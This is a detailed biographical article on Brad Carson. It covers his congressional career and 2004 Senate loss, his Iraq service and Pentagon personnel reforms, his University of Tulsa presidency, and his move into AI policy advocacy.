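# Brad Carson's career, from Oklahoma congressman to AI policy advocate

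## Education, two terms in Congress and the 2004 Senate race

Brad Carson (born 1967) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician from Oklahoma who now advocates for rules on artificial intelligence. He represented Oklahoma's 2nd district in the US House from January 2001 to January 2005, and ran unsuccessfully for the US Senate in November 2004. After a fellowship at Harvard in 2005, he ran Cherokee Nation Businesses, which the Cherokee Nation owns, until 2008. He served in Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer in 2008 and 2009 and taught at the University of Tulsa from 2010. President Barack Obama then made him general counsel of the Army (2012–2014) and Under Secretary of the Army, the service's second-highest civilian official (2014–2015). From April 2015 to April 2016 he was Obama's acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, in charge of recruitment, pay, health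 care and training across all the services. He advised the Boston Consulting Group and taught at the University of Virginia before serving as president of the University of Tulsa from July 2021 to May 2025. In 2024 he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the AI advocacy group he now leads full time. In 2025 he co-founded Public First, a network that spends money to help elect candidates who favour AI safeguards.

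Carson comes from a Cherokee family with roots in Oklahoma, but he spent much of his childhood elsewhere because the family moved for his father's job at the Bureau of Indian Affairs. His curriculum vitae, the University of Virginia's *Brad R. Carson*, lists him at Baylor University from 1985 to 1989. He then studied politics, philosophy and economics at Trinity College, Oxford, on a Rhodes Scholarship. According to SNAC's archival catalogue entry *Carson, Brad, 1967-*, he was Baylor's first Rhodes Scholar in 55 years. He graduated first in his class from the University of Oklahoma's law school in 1994 and joined Crowe & Dunlevy, a large Oklahoma firm, as an antitrust lawyer. In 1997 he won a year-long White House Fellowship, which he spent at the Pentagon as a special assistant to the Secretary of Defense. He was back at the firm in 1999 and was running for Congress by the spring of 2000.

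### Winning Oklahoma's 2nd district

A Democrat had a better chance in the district, which covered northeastern Oklahoma, than in the state as a whole. Registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans there five to two, and Democrats had held the seat for decades until Tom Coburn, a Republican obstetrician from Muskogee, won it in 1994. Coburn had promised to serve only three terms, and he did not run again in 2000. With the seat open, the primary was the harder contest for a Democrat.

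Carson was 33 and had never run for office, but he had interned for Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman, and worked on one of Senator David Boren's campaigns. His main opponent, Bill Settle, chaired the appropriations committee in the state House. Settle raised $138,120 in the first quarter of 2000, double Carson's total, according to *Settle has raised twice as much as opponents, records show* (2000), a wire story carried by the Tulsa television station News On 6.

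Carson attacked Settle for taking donations from special interests, called for limits on campaign spending, and paid for a late run of television advertisements with $100,000 in personal loans. News On 6's *First-time candidate no newcomer to politics* (2000) reported that Carson had himself received $5,000 from BIPAC, a business interest group that normally backed Republicans. Settle countered that Carson's law firm had sued to block a state law regulating health insurers. Carson replied that he had never represented a health insurer and had no part in the suit. The two men hardly differed on policy.

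Carson led the first round on 22 August with 45% to Settle's 39%. Oklahoma requires a majority, so they went to a runoff on 19 September, which Carson won. In November he beat Andy Ewing, a Muskogee car dealer whom Coburn had picked as his successor, by 55% to 42%, with a Libertarian taking the rest. George W. Bush easily carried the state the same day, and Carson became the only Democrat in Oklahoma's congressional delegation.

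Oklahoma then lost one of its six House seats after the 2000 census, and the new map made the 2nd district considerably safer for a Democrat. In 2002 Carson beat Mike Mass, a state representative, in the primary and the Republican Kent Pharaoh in November, by 74% to 26%. Some of his 19-point improvement on 2000 must have come from incumbency, but the new boundaries also contributed a good deal. When the seat came open in 2004, Dan Boren, a Democrat with a famous Oklahoma surname, won 66% in the same district, according to the official returns of the Clerk of the House.

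### The House record

In the House, Carson sat on the Transportation, Natural Resources and Small Business committees and joined the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of moderate and conservative Democrats. In his best-known vote, on 10 October 2002, he was one of 81 House Democrats who voted to authorise President Bush to use force against Iraq. Most House Democrats voted against it. Carson still defended the war during his Senate campaign, and he later served in it.

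On other questions he stood somewhere between the parties:

- He favoured the ban on the late-term procedure that its opponents call partial-birth abortion, but opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that then protected abortion rights.
- He endorsed much of Bush's tax-cutting programme, and in 2004 opposed John Kerry's plan to raise taxes on the top 2% of earners.
- He did not support the budget plan for fiscal 2005, which Republicans held against him.

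The bills he cosponsored were more local. GovInfo's *Carson, Brad (a Representative from Oklahoma)*, an index of his cosponsorships in 2002, includes bills on emergency aid for farmers, earlier retirement pay for reservists, and the state and tribal shares of a fund for cleaning up abandoned mines. Cosponsoring a bill requires very little of a member, but the list fits a rural district with a large Native American population.

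The Washington Examiner's *The Perfect Democrat?* (2004), Beth Henary's profile of Carson for the conservative Weekly Standard, cites an analysis in which he voted with his fellow Democrats about 75% of the time and with President Bush 50% of the time. The American Conservative Union, which scores members from 0 to 100, gave him a 40 for 2002, twice Kerry's score. By these rough measures he was one of the more conservative Democrats in the House, though opponents could truthfully point out that he usually sided with his party. An unnamed Republican congressman told Henary that every vote had been "a calculation for a run for the U.S. Senate", a charge that is easy to make against anyone who represents a mixed electorate and hard to disprove.

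### The race against Coburn

In October 2003, Carson announced his candidacy for the Senate seat that Don Nickles, a Republican, was giving up after four terms. Coburn entered the race late and beat the party establishment's candidate in the Republican primary. He had an unusual advantage over Carson because he had represented about three-quarters of Carson's district. In August, The Washington Times (2004) quoted Keith Gaddie, a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma, who did not think the Democrats could win.

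To win, Carson had to run 20 points ahead of Kerry, his party's presidential nominee, according to *A War of Words in Oklahoma* (2004) in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. Calling Coburn too conservative would not work in Oklahoma, so Carson called him too extreme, and Coburn's own remarks gave him material. Coburn described the race as good against evil, called state legislators "crapheads", and claimed that lesbianism was rampant in the schools of southeastern Oklahoma, a remark he later said was taken out of context. He had also called for the death penalty for doctors who performed abortions, except to save the mother's life.

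Carson also argued that Coburn would not bring federal money to Oklahoma. Coburn disliked federal spending on local projects and had opposed the road bill, the farm bill and the prescription drug benefit for the elderly. Carson talked about rural health centres and bad roads, and published a 65-page magazine of plans for western Oklahoma alone.

In September Salon's *Medicine man* (2004) uncovered an old malpractice suit in which a patient, 20 at the time, alleged that Coburn had sterilised her without consent while operating on an ectopic pregnancy. Coburn said she had consented orally. The suit had ended years earlier without a finding against him. In October Carson's campaign ran the advertisement that people remembered, which charged that Coburn "sterilized an underage girl without her consent" and then committed Medicaid fraud.

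The advertisement had some factual basis. Coburn had testified that he charged the procedure to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor, knowing that it did not cover sterilisation for anyone under 21. But a woman of 20 was presumably "underage" only under that rule, and News On 6 (2004) noted that the fraud accusation came from Democrats, not from any agency that investigates such claims. In another advertisement, Carson faulted Coburn for not voting for more disaster money after the 1999 tornadoes, but The Daily Oklahoman found that Coburn had voted for the appropriation covering that period.

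Republicans portrayed Carson as a liberal. Mailings showed him beside Kerry, Hillary Clinton and Edward Kennedy, and the Club for Growth, an anti-tax group, accused him of proposing $787 billion in new spending. Nickles told donors that Carson was "a vote for Ted Kennedy and Hillary Clinton to run the Senate". Anti-abortion groups said Carson was sounding pro-life to win votes, while Carson accused Coburn of supporting abortion.

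For a while the race looked winnable. A poll that Shapard (2004), in *U.S. Senate race, Carson adds to his lead*, reported on 24 September had Carson ahead by 44.1% to 37.2%. Shapard described the lead as outside the 4.1-point margin of error, but that margin applies to each candidate's share. For the gap between two candidates it is nearer 7.5 points, so the lead was never as solid as it sounded, and nearly a fifth of voters had not decided. By mid-October the polls were level. The returns on 2 November were not:

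| Oklahoma, November 2004 | Republican | Democrat | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Bush 959,792 (65.6%) | Kerry 503,966 (34.4%) | none |
| Senate | Coburn 763,433 (52.8%) | Carson 596,750 (41.2%) | Sheila Bilyeu 86,663 (6.0%) |

Carson finished almost seven points ahead of Kerry, while Coburn finished 13 points behind Bush. Coburn received about 196,000 fewer votes than Bush, but Carson received only about 93,000 more than Kerry. Most of the difference went to Bilyeu, an independent whose main appeal was that she was neither Carson nor Coburn. Even with all her votes, Carson would have lost by 80,000.

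Gary Jones, the state Republican chairman, thought Carson's negative advertising had backfired, as News On 6's *Republican Dr Tom Coburn wins Oklahoma's US Senate race* (2004) reported. Bilyeu's 6% is at least consistent with that. Carson gave a different account to the columnist Matt Miller, published in Maine's Sun Journal. He said he had learned that a Senate race depends on "which team you're on", and that the warning about Kennedy and Clinton had moved ordinary voters, though he had expected it to interest only political insiders. He also pointed to the churches, the one real grassroots organisation in much of the state, where some ministers had preached that a vote for him was a sin.

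### "Vote righteously"

Carson wrote about the churches in what is probably his best-known essay, *Vote Righteously!* (Carson, 2004), published in the liberal magazine *The New Republic*. It describes a Sunday in September at a Baptist church in Sallisaw, one of the most Democratic towns in Oklahoma. The pastor had invited both candidates, on successive Sundays, to discuss how Jesus would vote. A screen showed a picture of a fetus, 20 feet square. After questioning Carson, himself a Baptist, the pastor told the congregation that "pro-choice terrorists" were more dangerous than al-Qaeda and that they must all vote righteously. Carson had seen that phrase on church signs all over the state, but he wrote that he didn't grasp until Sallisaw that it expressed the views of millions.

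Carson argues that the culture war is a conflict "about modernity itself" and not about any particular policy, so banning abortion or gay marriage would not end it. He thinks the country is divided over whether nationality is an accident of birth or a source of identity and political legitimacy, and whether people choose who they are or their family's culture settles it before they are born. It is also divided, he thinks, over whether a person is a free-standing individual or a link in a long chain, and whether honour and shame still count for anything. Carson claims that most Oklahomans care more about these questions than about health care, the minimum wage or farm subsidies, and knowingly vote accordingly. In his view, the Democratic Party lost because it "uncritically embraces a modernity that so many others reject".

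Carson was arguing against Thomas Frank, whose book *What's the Matter with Kansas?* had argued that Republicans used cultural grievances to win working people's votes against their economic interests. Frank offered a rival explanation of the defeat, but he was not replying to Carson. *Why They Won* treats the culture war as just as powerful, but blames Democrats for accommodating their opponents and adopting their faith in the market. Cavanaugh (2004), in *The hopes and dreams of the common man*, quoted Frank's remedy, which was that Democrats must meet cultural populism with "genuine economic populism".

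The Oklahoma race does not settle whether Frank was right. Carson lost after campaigning on roads, farm money and drug benefits, which seems to count against Frank. But he had also backed much of the Bush tax cuts, so voters never saw the kind of campaign Frank was recommending.

Carson's thesis that voters were in revolt against modernity is even harder to reconcile with their willingness to elect Democrats to run the state. In 2004 Oklahoma had a Democratic governor, attorney general, treasurer and auditor, and Carson himself won several rural counties, including Choctaw County by 24 points. Miller concluded that these voters disliked *national* Democrats, and Jon Cowan of Third Way, a centrist advocacy group, blamed the party's "brand". That explanation fits the returns better and doesn't depend on a philosophical argument, but it doesn't explain why the brand had become so poor. Carson's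 essay is still useful on that question.

Carson had made a similar diagnosis before his defeat, writing in The Weekly Standard in 2002 that blue-collar Americans had "largely rebuffed" his party. In the essay, he offers no remedy and leaves the questions to philosophers. He told Miller that hardly anyone below a presidential candidate could change how voters saw the party. The Washington Times (2004), a conservative paper, reprinted passages within days. Some Democrats were less pleased, and Carson recalls the piece as "a bit controversial in some circles".

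He now calls it "fairly prescient", in an interview for Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*. His old district, redrawn three times since his first race, gave its Republican congressman 74% of the vote in 2024, the same share Carson took in 2002. He said a Democrat could not win there today without "a 10-year reclamation effort". He expects the party to win the presidency sometimes but to struggle in the Senate and even the House, because it has no message for much of the country outside its strongholds. He wants it to focus on the working class, and thinks addressing the cost of living is a good start but will not be enough unless voters also believe a candidate shares their values. Asked who he hoped would run for president in 2028, he said, "A Democrat who can win". By November 2026 Politico was reporting that he was likely to run himself, according to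 Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026).

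## Iraq service and the Pentagon posts

After the Harvard fellowship, Carson went home to Claremore, Oklahoma, and joined Cherokee Nation Businesses, first as a director and then as chief executive. It was one of the largest companies in the state, with thousands of employees and revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Carson had never run anything of that size, but he knew Indian law, which many of the company's in-house lawyers worked on. He left in December 2008 to go to Iraq and joined the company's board after he returned.

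### Bomb investigations in Iraq

Carson deployed to Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer but worked with the Army. He ran the weapons intelligence teams attached to the 84th Explosive Ordnance Disposal Battalion in the nine southern provinces. His teams worked alongside the battalion's bomb disposal soldiers at seven bases, examining blast sites, weapons caches and smuggling routes to investigate the networks behind the bombs. He received the Army Achievement Medal and the Bronze Star, which the military gives for meritorious service in a war zone as well as for heroism. He lists both in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for the Honorable Brad R. Carson* (2016), his written answers to senators before a later confirmation hearing.

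Carson and Lindsey Graham both voted on the Iraq war in Congress and later served there in uniform. Graham, who voted for the war as a House member from South Carolina, served short periods of reserve duty in Iraq in 2007 as an Air Force lawyer. Carson did a full deployment and worked much closer to the bombs. Profiles describe Carson as the only person who voted on the war in Congress and then fought in it, but whether that is true depends on what "fought" means.

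### General counsel and Under Secretary of the Army

Carson met Barack Obama in 2004, when both were running for the Senate, and endorsed him for president in 2006, before Obama had declared. In September 2011 Obama nominated Carson, who was then teaching in Tulsa, as general counsel of the Army, its chief lawyer. The Senate confirmed him that December without objection. By his own account, he oversaw all legal matters arising from the Army's operations worldwide and gave advice at nearly every meeting of its senior leaders. He says he worked on the diagnosis of soldiers' mental health conditions, on the Army's child care centres and on sexual assault, but gives no results. The Secretary of the Army, John McHugh, later awarded him a civilian service decoration for his service as general counsel (Martinez, 2014, *Under Secretary honored for strengthening the Army*).

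Obama nominated Carson as under secretary of the Army, its second-highest civilian post, in January 2014, and McHugh swore him in on 28 March, according to *Carson sworn in as 31st Under Secretary of U.S. Army* (Manning, 2014). As under secretary, Carson was also the Army's chief management officer and oversaw the daily business of a service with about 490,000 active-duty soldiers, more than 500,000 in the National Guard and Reserve, 330,000 civilians and a budget above $150 billion. He says he led the removal of management layers from Army headquarters and a complete rewrite of the Army Plan, the service's main planning document.

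Carson came to public notice over American troops' exposure to chemical weapons in Iraq. In October 2014 The New York Times reported that troops had found about 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs there after the 2003 invasion. Stars and Stripes' *Troops in Iraq we were exposed to chemical warfare agents* pointed out that these were decaying weapons from the 1980s, not products of the active weapons programme that the Bush administration had used to justify the war. They still injured the soldiers who handled them. *Army Denies it Sought to Hide Troops' Chemical Exposure in Iraq* (Jordan, 2015) recounts some of what soldiers told the Times. A sergeant with mustard burns said he could not get hospital treatment or evacuation even after his commander had asked for it. A lieutenant said that after two of his men were exposed to the nerve agent sarin, his unit had orders to tell relatives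 that it was only "industrial chemicals".

The Pentagon then searched the health surveys troops fill in after deployment and found 629 reports of possible exposure. Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, put Carson in charge of a working group to identify the affected troops and arrange their care. On 25 March 2015 Carson apologised. He told the Times that the Army had the right medical procedures but "failed in some cases to implement" them.

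According to Agent Orange Zone (2015), a blog that reposted the newspaper's report, Carson promised that the services would contact veterans who might have been exposed, interview them and give some a full medical examination. The veterans would get written proof of exposure and corrected medical records, and the Department of Veterans Affairs would receive the same information, which would help them claim benefits. The plan also covered chlorine, which insurgents had used as a makeshift weapon. The Army reversed an earlier refusal and approved a Purple Heart, the medal for troops wounded by the enemy, for a soldier with burns from mustard agent.

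Carson apologised for the medical care, but his office would not accept that there had been a cover-up. His spokeswoman, Juanita Chang, told Jordan that any orders to keep quiet were probably meant to stop the enemy from learning which weapons caches the Americans had found. That may explain the Army's public silence, but it is a poor reason for misleading families about what had hurt the soldiers.

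The military set up the new system in 2015. Carson had said it would help "any person who was exposed", but a later Times report, archived by News Sniffer, describes a narrower system in which veterans could have their records updated if an examination found injuries from a likely or confirmed exposure.

### Force of the Future

On 2 April 2015, a week after the apology, Carson became acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness at the request of Ash Carter, who had succeeded Hagel. He also kept his Army title until the end of June. The office sets policy on recruitment, pay, health care, promotion, families and the reserves, and advises the Secretary on whether units are ready to fight. *The Way Ahead for the Next Under Secretary of Defense*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts it among the most powerful national security jobs that nobody has heard of.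 Few people stayed in it for long, and Carson thought he was the ninth to hold it in seven years.

Carter had already announced Force of the Future in March at his old high school in Pennsylvania. He feared that rigid military careers would deter talented young people, especially those with scarce skills such as cyber warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's top personnel official resigns* (2016). Carson wrote him a memo on how to implement the idea, and Carter told him to carry it out.

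Carson thought the main problem was how the military managed careers. Under the "up-or-out" rule, officers who miss promotion must eventually leave, so they hurry from post to post to collect the experience that promotion boards want. In June 2015 he told an Army audience that people moved in and out of important jobs too fast (Lopez, 2015, *To become 'force of future,' Army must fix personnel churn*). He also worried about recruitment, since only 29% of young Americans met the standards for service without a waiver, and about retaining women, who were leaving at much higher rates than men.

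Carson did not think basic pay was the problem. In his written answers, he cited a study in which enlisted troops out-earned more than 90% of civilians with similar education and experience, and officers out-earned more than 83%. The figures were from 2009, but they help explain why so many of his proposals were about careers and family life.

Three working groups with members from every service produced more than 120 position papers. Carson and a small staff boiled these down to 81 proposals, which reached Carter in August 2015. Carter's deputy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs then went through them with the services' second-ranking officers and civilians. Carter released the results in stages, which Military Times listed:

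| Stage | Main measures |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | An online system to match troops with jobs; a civilian chief recruiting officer; an exit survey for people leaving; more fellowships in private companies |
| January 2016 | Maternity leave of 12 weeks, and 14 days for fathers; longer hours at child care centres; more chance to stay at one base; cover for freezing eggs or sperm |
| Under consideration in March 2016 | Loosening up-or-out; relaxing the rule that officers must serve in joint posts; letting mid-career civilians join above the lowest ranks |

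The hardest changes came last because many of them needed an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Sec. Carter Moves Away from Pentagon Changes* (2015) cited a report that Carter's November speech had left out many of the ambitious ideas officials had discussed earlier in the year. By February 2016, Carson wrote, Carter had approved "more than three dozen" of the 81 proposals. As far as Carson knew, the department was actively carrying out only two: the longer maternity leave and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technology specialists. Carson's proposals fit admirers' description of Force of the Future as the largest change in military personnel policy in nearly 50 years, but the changes in force when he left were smaller.

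### Women in combat and transgender service

Carter decided in December 2015 to open every combat job to women, and Carson helped carry out the decision. He says he personally reviewed each service's plan, and he sat on the group that supervised the first steps. A Marine Corps study had added to evidence that women suffered two or three times as many training injuries as men. Senators asked him in writing whether women should therefore carry lighter loads. He said no. Anyone who met the standard for a job should be able to do it, he said, and the standard should stay the same.

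He had a larger role in the policy on transgender troops, because he led the review that Carter ordered in July 2015. Carson said the services had asked for guidance. They had 77 openly transgender members, some among the best in their units. Commanders did not want to discharge them, but the regulations seemed to exclude them. The review was still under way when Carson left. Carter lifted the ban in June 2016, but President Trump restricted transgender service in his first term. President Biden reopened it, and Trump barred it again in 2025.

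A memorandum Carson issued in February 2016 drew less attention. It dealt with veterans who had been discharged on bad terms and may have had undiagnosed post-traumatic stress. Hagel had told the review boards in 2014 to treat such cases more generously, and by Carson's figures the success rate had risen from 5% to 40%. The memorandum gave veterans of any era the right to a fresh review, even if the time limit had passed.

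### The confirmation hearing

By then Carson's own position was in legal trouble. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits who may temporarily fill a post that requires Senate confirmation. In August 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that an official generally cannot hold such a post on an acting basis while also being the nominee for it. Carson had been doing both since July. John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained to Obama on 30 November. Carson gave up the title of acting under secretary, and from 5 January 2016 he was acting principal deputy, the second-ranking job in the same office. Reference works usually list him as acting under secretary until April 2016, but he held that title for only about nine months.

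This did not satisfy McCain, because the deputy could exercise nearly all the powers of the vacant post. It also made lobbying for his own reforms awkward for Carson. Defense One's *Why Is The Pentagon's Personnel-Reform Chief Stepping Down?* (2016) observed that he should have been visiting Congress regularly, but McCain did not want to hear that Carson was still in charge of the reforms. Carson mostly stayed away, which became the next complaint against him.

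McCain raised Force of the Future at once at the 25 February hearing, calling it "an outrageous waste of official time and resources" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Consider the Nominations of Honorable Brad R. Carson*, 2016). He asked why Carson had briefed unions, think tanks and foreign officials but never the committee. Carson replied that he had never turned down a request, that his office had sent the proposals over, and that he had discussed them with committee staff in August. McCain said his staff remembered that meeting as a routine talk about the nomination. He added that officials with major plans ask to brief Congress and do not wait for an invitation. Carson offered to come back that afternoon with his spreadsheets.

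On the Vacancies Act, Carson said that nobody had questioned the appointment when he took it, and that he had given up the title after McCain's letter. McCain was right about the law, as the Supreme Court confirmed when it upheld the appeals court in 2017. But Carson had taken the job in April 2015, before he was the nominee and four months before the appeals court ruled.

McCain made his best argument when he asked why the Pentagon was adding expensive benefits to keep people while the Army was shrinking and pushing out 3,000 captains who wanted to stay. Joni Ernst of Iowa and Mike Lee of Utah attacked Carson's stated ambition to make the department the country's "most progressive employer". Lee said the service members he met worried about training and equipment and had never mentioned progressive employment.

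Carson answered that everything he had done was meant to improve the military's ability to fight. He cited surveys in which women said they were leaving for family reasons, and said that the military retained women through ten years of service at only a third of the rate for men. He also described meeting former Army Rangers at Harvard Business School who had left because the personnel bureaucracy wore them down. McCain's point about the captains does not refute Carson's argument, because a shrinking army can still lose the people it most wants to keep. But the Rangers were complaining about bureaucracy, which longer child care hours would not fix. Carson also gave the senators no estimate of how many people the new benefits would retain.

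Jeff Sessions of Alabama said senior officers felt that Carson had consulted them too late. Carson insisted that the services had taken part from the first day, and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about the role of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Dan Sullivan of Alaska wanted a bigger Army than the planned 450,000 soldiers. Carson agreed in principle but said there was no money. His figures were hard to reconcile. He said 10,000 soldiers cost about $1 billion, so the 40,000 needed to reach 490,000 would cost about $4 billion, but he then said that an Army of that size would require another $30 billion to $50 billion a year for the department.

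James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who had backed Carson's earlier nominations, may have made the most damaging intervention. He said whistleblowers had complained of a hostile work environment in Carson's office. He admitted he could not tell whether the complaints had merit, but he asked for a formal assessment and asked the committee to delay its vote until the assessment was done. Carson denied the allegation and agreed to the assessment.

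### Resignation and what survived

The committee never voted. On 14 March Carson told his staff by email that he would leave on 8 April, and his senior adviser, Morgan Plummer, left with him. The email, obtained by Military Times, cited the work already done, the "low likelihood of confirmation" and the little time left in Obama's term. He gave a different account on 11 April at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Washington Examiner's *Personnel chief says exit from Pentagon not driven by politics* reports him saying that he was tired, that the work was finished and that the decision "really wasn't driven by the politics". The email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time and for his own staff.

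At the same event, Carson said the Pentagon still had no authority to hire the people it most needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Recruiting the Best Cyber Operators*. Top graduates could earn twice as much at companies like Google, and start immediately instead of waiting for a security clearance. He kept working on the subject after he left government, writing a long series of articles on military reform for the online journal War on the Rocks.

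The reforms did better than the nomination. *Force of the Future Might Survive Attack on Its Architect* (Philpott, 2016) quotes a senior defence official as saying that no senator at the hearing had threatened to undo any particular measure. Carter announced the third and fourth stages two months after Carson left (Pellerin, *Carter Unveils Next Wave of Force of the Future Initiatives*). Since the end of 2022, both mothers and fathers in the military have been entitled to 12 weeks of parental leave. Up-or-out is still the general rule for officers, but in 2018 the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act allowed them to postpone consideration for promotion and let the services bring in civilian experts at ranks as high as colonel.

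## University teaching and the Tulsa presidency

Carson taught at three universities before becoming a university president. In January 2005, the month he left Congress, he began a semester's fellowship at Harvard, where he taught US politics. In January 2010 he became a professor of business and law at the University of Tulsa. He also directed the National Energy Policy Institute, a non-profit funded by the family foundation of George Kaiser, an Oklahoma billionaire. He wrote about the economics of renewable energy and taught courses on subjects including energy policy, property law, game theory, globalisation, and law and literature, according to the University of Tulsa's *TU welcomes President Brad Carson*.

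After leaving the Pentagon, Carson taught national security and public sector innovation at the University of Virginia. Some biographies give 2017 as his starting year, but the University of Tulsa and the Associated Press' *University of Tulsa Selects Ex-Congressman as Next President* (2021) give 2018. The Associated Press was reporting the university's announcement, so the two may be one source, but 2018 is still the safer date.

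### The university he took over

The University of Tulsa, a private university with about 3,000 undergraduates, had been short of money for years. NonDoc (2025), an Oklahoma news site, quotes a 2019 account by Jacob Howland, then a philosophy professor at the university. Howland put the 2016 deficit at $26 million. The faculty had received no raises since 2015, and for nine months the university stopped paying into their retirement accounts. Most of the losses came from athletics, and much of the rest from the law school and an art museum the university managed for the city.

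By that account, many of the cuts fell on the humanities, although they were not the main drain on the budget. In April 2019 President Gerard Clancy announced a restructuring called True Commitment. It eliminated 40% of academic programmes, including philosophy, religion, music, theatre, chemistry and mathematics, and replaced departments with large divisions. Howland's summary appears in BatesLine's *University of Tulsa guts Honors College after successful opening year* (2025), a post on a local blog. More than 300 people protested the day after the announcement, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Protests Follow Announcement of Cutbacks at TU* (2019).

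Later that year the faculty voted no confidence in Clancy. He resigned in January 2020 because of a medical episode, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *University Of Tulsa Announces Former Defense Official, Congressman As New President*. Janet Levit, the provost who had carried out the restructuring with him, ran the university until Carson arrived.

The finances were still poor. In December 2019 the rating agency Moody's cut the university's bonds to Baa3, one step above junk. It cited a 24% fall in tuition revenue after scholarships between 2015 and 2019, the student newspaper reported (The Collegian's *TU bond rating drop may signal further cuts*).

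The trustees chose Carson unanimously in April 2021. Critics of True Commitment had blamed trustees with ties to Kaiser's foundation, and Michael Bates, who writes BatesLine, assumed that the board had hired Carson to entrench the cuts. Bates later admitted that what Carson did instead surprised him.

### Restored degrees and the Honors College

Carson began with more budget cuts, though small ones. Under a plan that faculty heard about in September 2021, each of the four colleges would lose 3% of its unrestricted budget, while athletics and the administration would lose 5%. Carson reportedly ruled out layoffs and any cut to faculty salaries or travel money. Walsh's *New budget cuts revealed at faculty meeting* describes strong approval of the new president at the meeting.

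The university then restored its undergraduate degrees in music, philosophy and religion, and its graduate programmes in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It credited Karen Petersen, the dean of arts and sciences, with leading the restoration of the undergraduate degrees (University of Tulsa's *Dean Petersen appointed president of Hendrix College*). Many of the other programmes that True Commitment had eliminated did not return.

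Reviving philosophy also helped Carson recruit Jennifer Frey, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, as dean of an honors college. In May 2021 Frey tweeted that Tulsa had "murdered" its liberal arts simply because it could. Carson replied that the university was not that bad, but he conceded much of her criticism and paid her to repeat it in a lecture on campus that November. During the visit he asked if she would run an honors college based on great books. She refused, because joining a university without a philosophy department would be "professional suicide". Carson revived the department while Frey advised on the college, and he offered her the job in December 2022. Frey told the story on a podcast of the American Council of Trustees and Alumni (2025), a group that campaigns for changes in higher education.

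Frey became dean in 2023, and the college was due to take its first students in autumn 2024 (University of Tulsa's *TU announces new Honors College, inaugural dean*). Students could combine it with any major. They took four seminars on classic texts, from Homer to Hannah Arendt, where they discussed the books rather than attending lectures. They also had to do at least 80 hours of community service and could live together in a hall of residence.

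According to Frey, the college increased enrolment by more than 500% and brought in millions of dollars in grants and gifts. The growth figure depends heavily on the starting point, because Tulsa already had an honors programme with 255 students in 2017, before Levit cut its budget. Frey spoke of running events for 500 students in 2025, roughly double the 2017 enrolment.

### Scholars, speech and concerts

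Carson's official biography at Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Brad Carson*, credits him with new engineering programmes and with making Tulsa the university with the most National Merit Scholars per capita in the country. These scholars are high school students who win a national academic competition, and Tulsa ranked first in 2022. This was a real success in recruiting able students, though a small university needs relatively few of them to rank first per capita. They also bring in little revenue if they come on large scholarships.

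In 2023 Tulsa became the first university in Oklahoma to earn a "green light" from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group that had helped Carson revise the university's policies. The rating covers written rules, not how administrators apply them. During Carson's presidency, The Collegian accused the university of censoring a satirical article, according to NonDoc.

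Carson wanted the university to be "the center of the city", he told Conrad (2025) in *Brad Carson to step down as President of University of Tulsa*. The university expanded its programmes in the downtown arts district and took over organising Mayfest, the city's arts festival. In 2023 Def Leppard, Mötley Crüe and Alice Cooper played at its football stadium, which had not held a major concert since 1990.

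When some people objected to the concert, Carson replied on Facebook that it was "very lucrative" and that the money would pay for longer hours at the campus Chick-fil-A and a Starbucks in the library. He also wrote that a year's education at Tulsa cost about $50,000 per student, that no student paid that much, and that most paid "far, far less".

NonDoc noted high turnover among law professors during Carson's presidency, and the law dean he had appointed in 2021 was stepping down as Carson left.

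### Resignation and the university's finances

On 6 May 2025 Carson announced that he would leave at the end of the month to lead Americans for Responsible Innovation, which he had co-founded while president, and a sister organisation. He told Conrad that he had so far worked on AI policy as a volunteer. He gave two reasons for leaving in his full statement, which appears in Johnson (2025), *University of Tulsa President Brad Carson announces plan to step down*. He called AI "the most important issue confronting the world today" and said its rules would likely be set over the next few years. He also said the university had reached "a culminating point", by which he probably meant a high point.

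The steering committee of the Faculty Senate voted unanimously to thank Carson for leading "a period of renewal and growth" (University of Tulsa (2025)), six years after the faculty revolted against his predecessor.

According to Carson's official biography, he increased both enrolment and net tuition revenue. The university's announcement also said enrolment rose, but neither document gives a number. Carson's farewell statement offered more specific evidence of a recovery: an A- rating from Standard & Poor's, a $30 million gift, restored retirement benefits, higher pay and the first clean report from the university's accreditors in more than 20 years. An A- is three steps above the equivalent of the Baa3 that Moody's gave in 2019, although the two agencies rate independently. According to BatesLine's *Reactions to Frey New York Times op-ed on dismantling of TU Honors* (2025), the Association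 of Governing Boards gave Tulsa's trustees an award in January 2025 that cited "stronger finances".

The university's situation looked much worse after Stacy Leeds, previously a law school dean in Arizona, became president in July 2026. That September, Leeds told staff that the university had built up $130 million of debt over about 30 years. She told The Collegian, in *President Leeds outlines plan to revitalize university* (2026), that the new freshman class was as small as it had been "for a very long time". In October she cut the staff by just under 9% as part of $25 million in savings. According to The Collegian's *TU eliminates almost 9% of workforce as part of financial restructuring efforts* (2026), Leeds said the savings would give the university its first positive cash flow since fiscal 2021, but it still owed more than $90 million in short-term debt.

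Fiscal 2021 ended at about the time Carson took office. If Leeds is right, the university did not have positive cash flow in any full year of his presidency. His biography could still be accurate, because enrolment and tuition revenue can both rise while costs rise faster. Carson had raised salaries, restored benefits and opened a new college. After a 24% fall, even a modest recovery in tuition revenue would count as an increase. But the claims leave out the most important fact about the university's finances, that it was still running short of cash.

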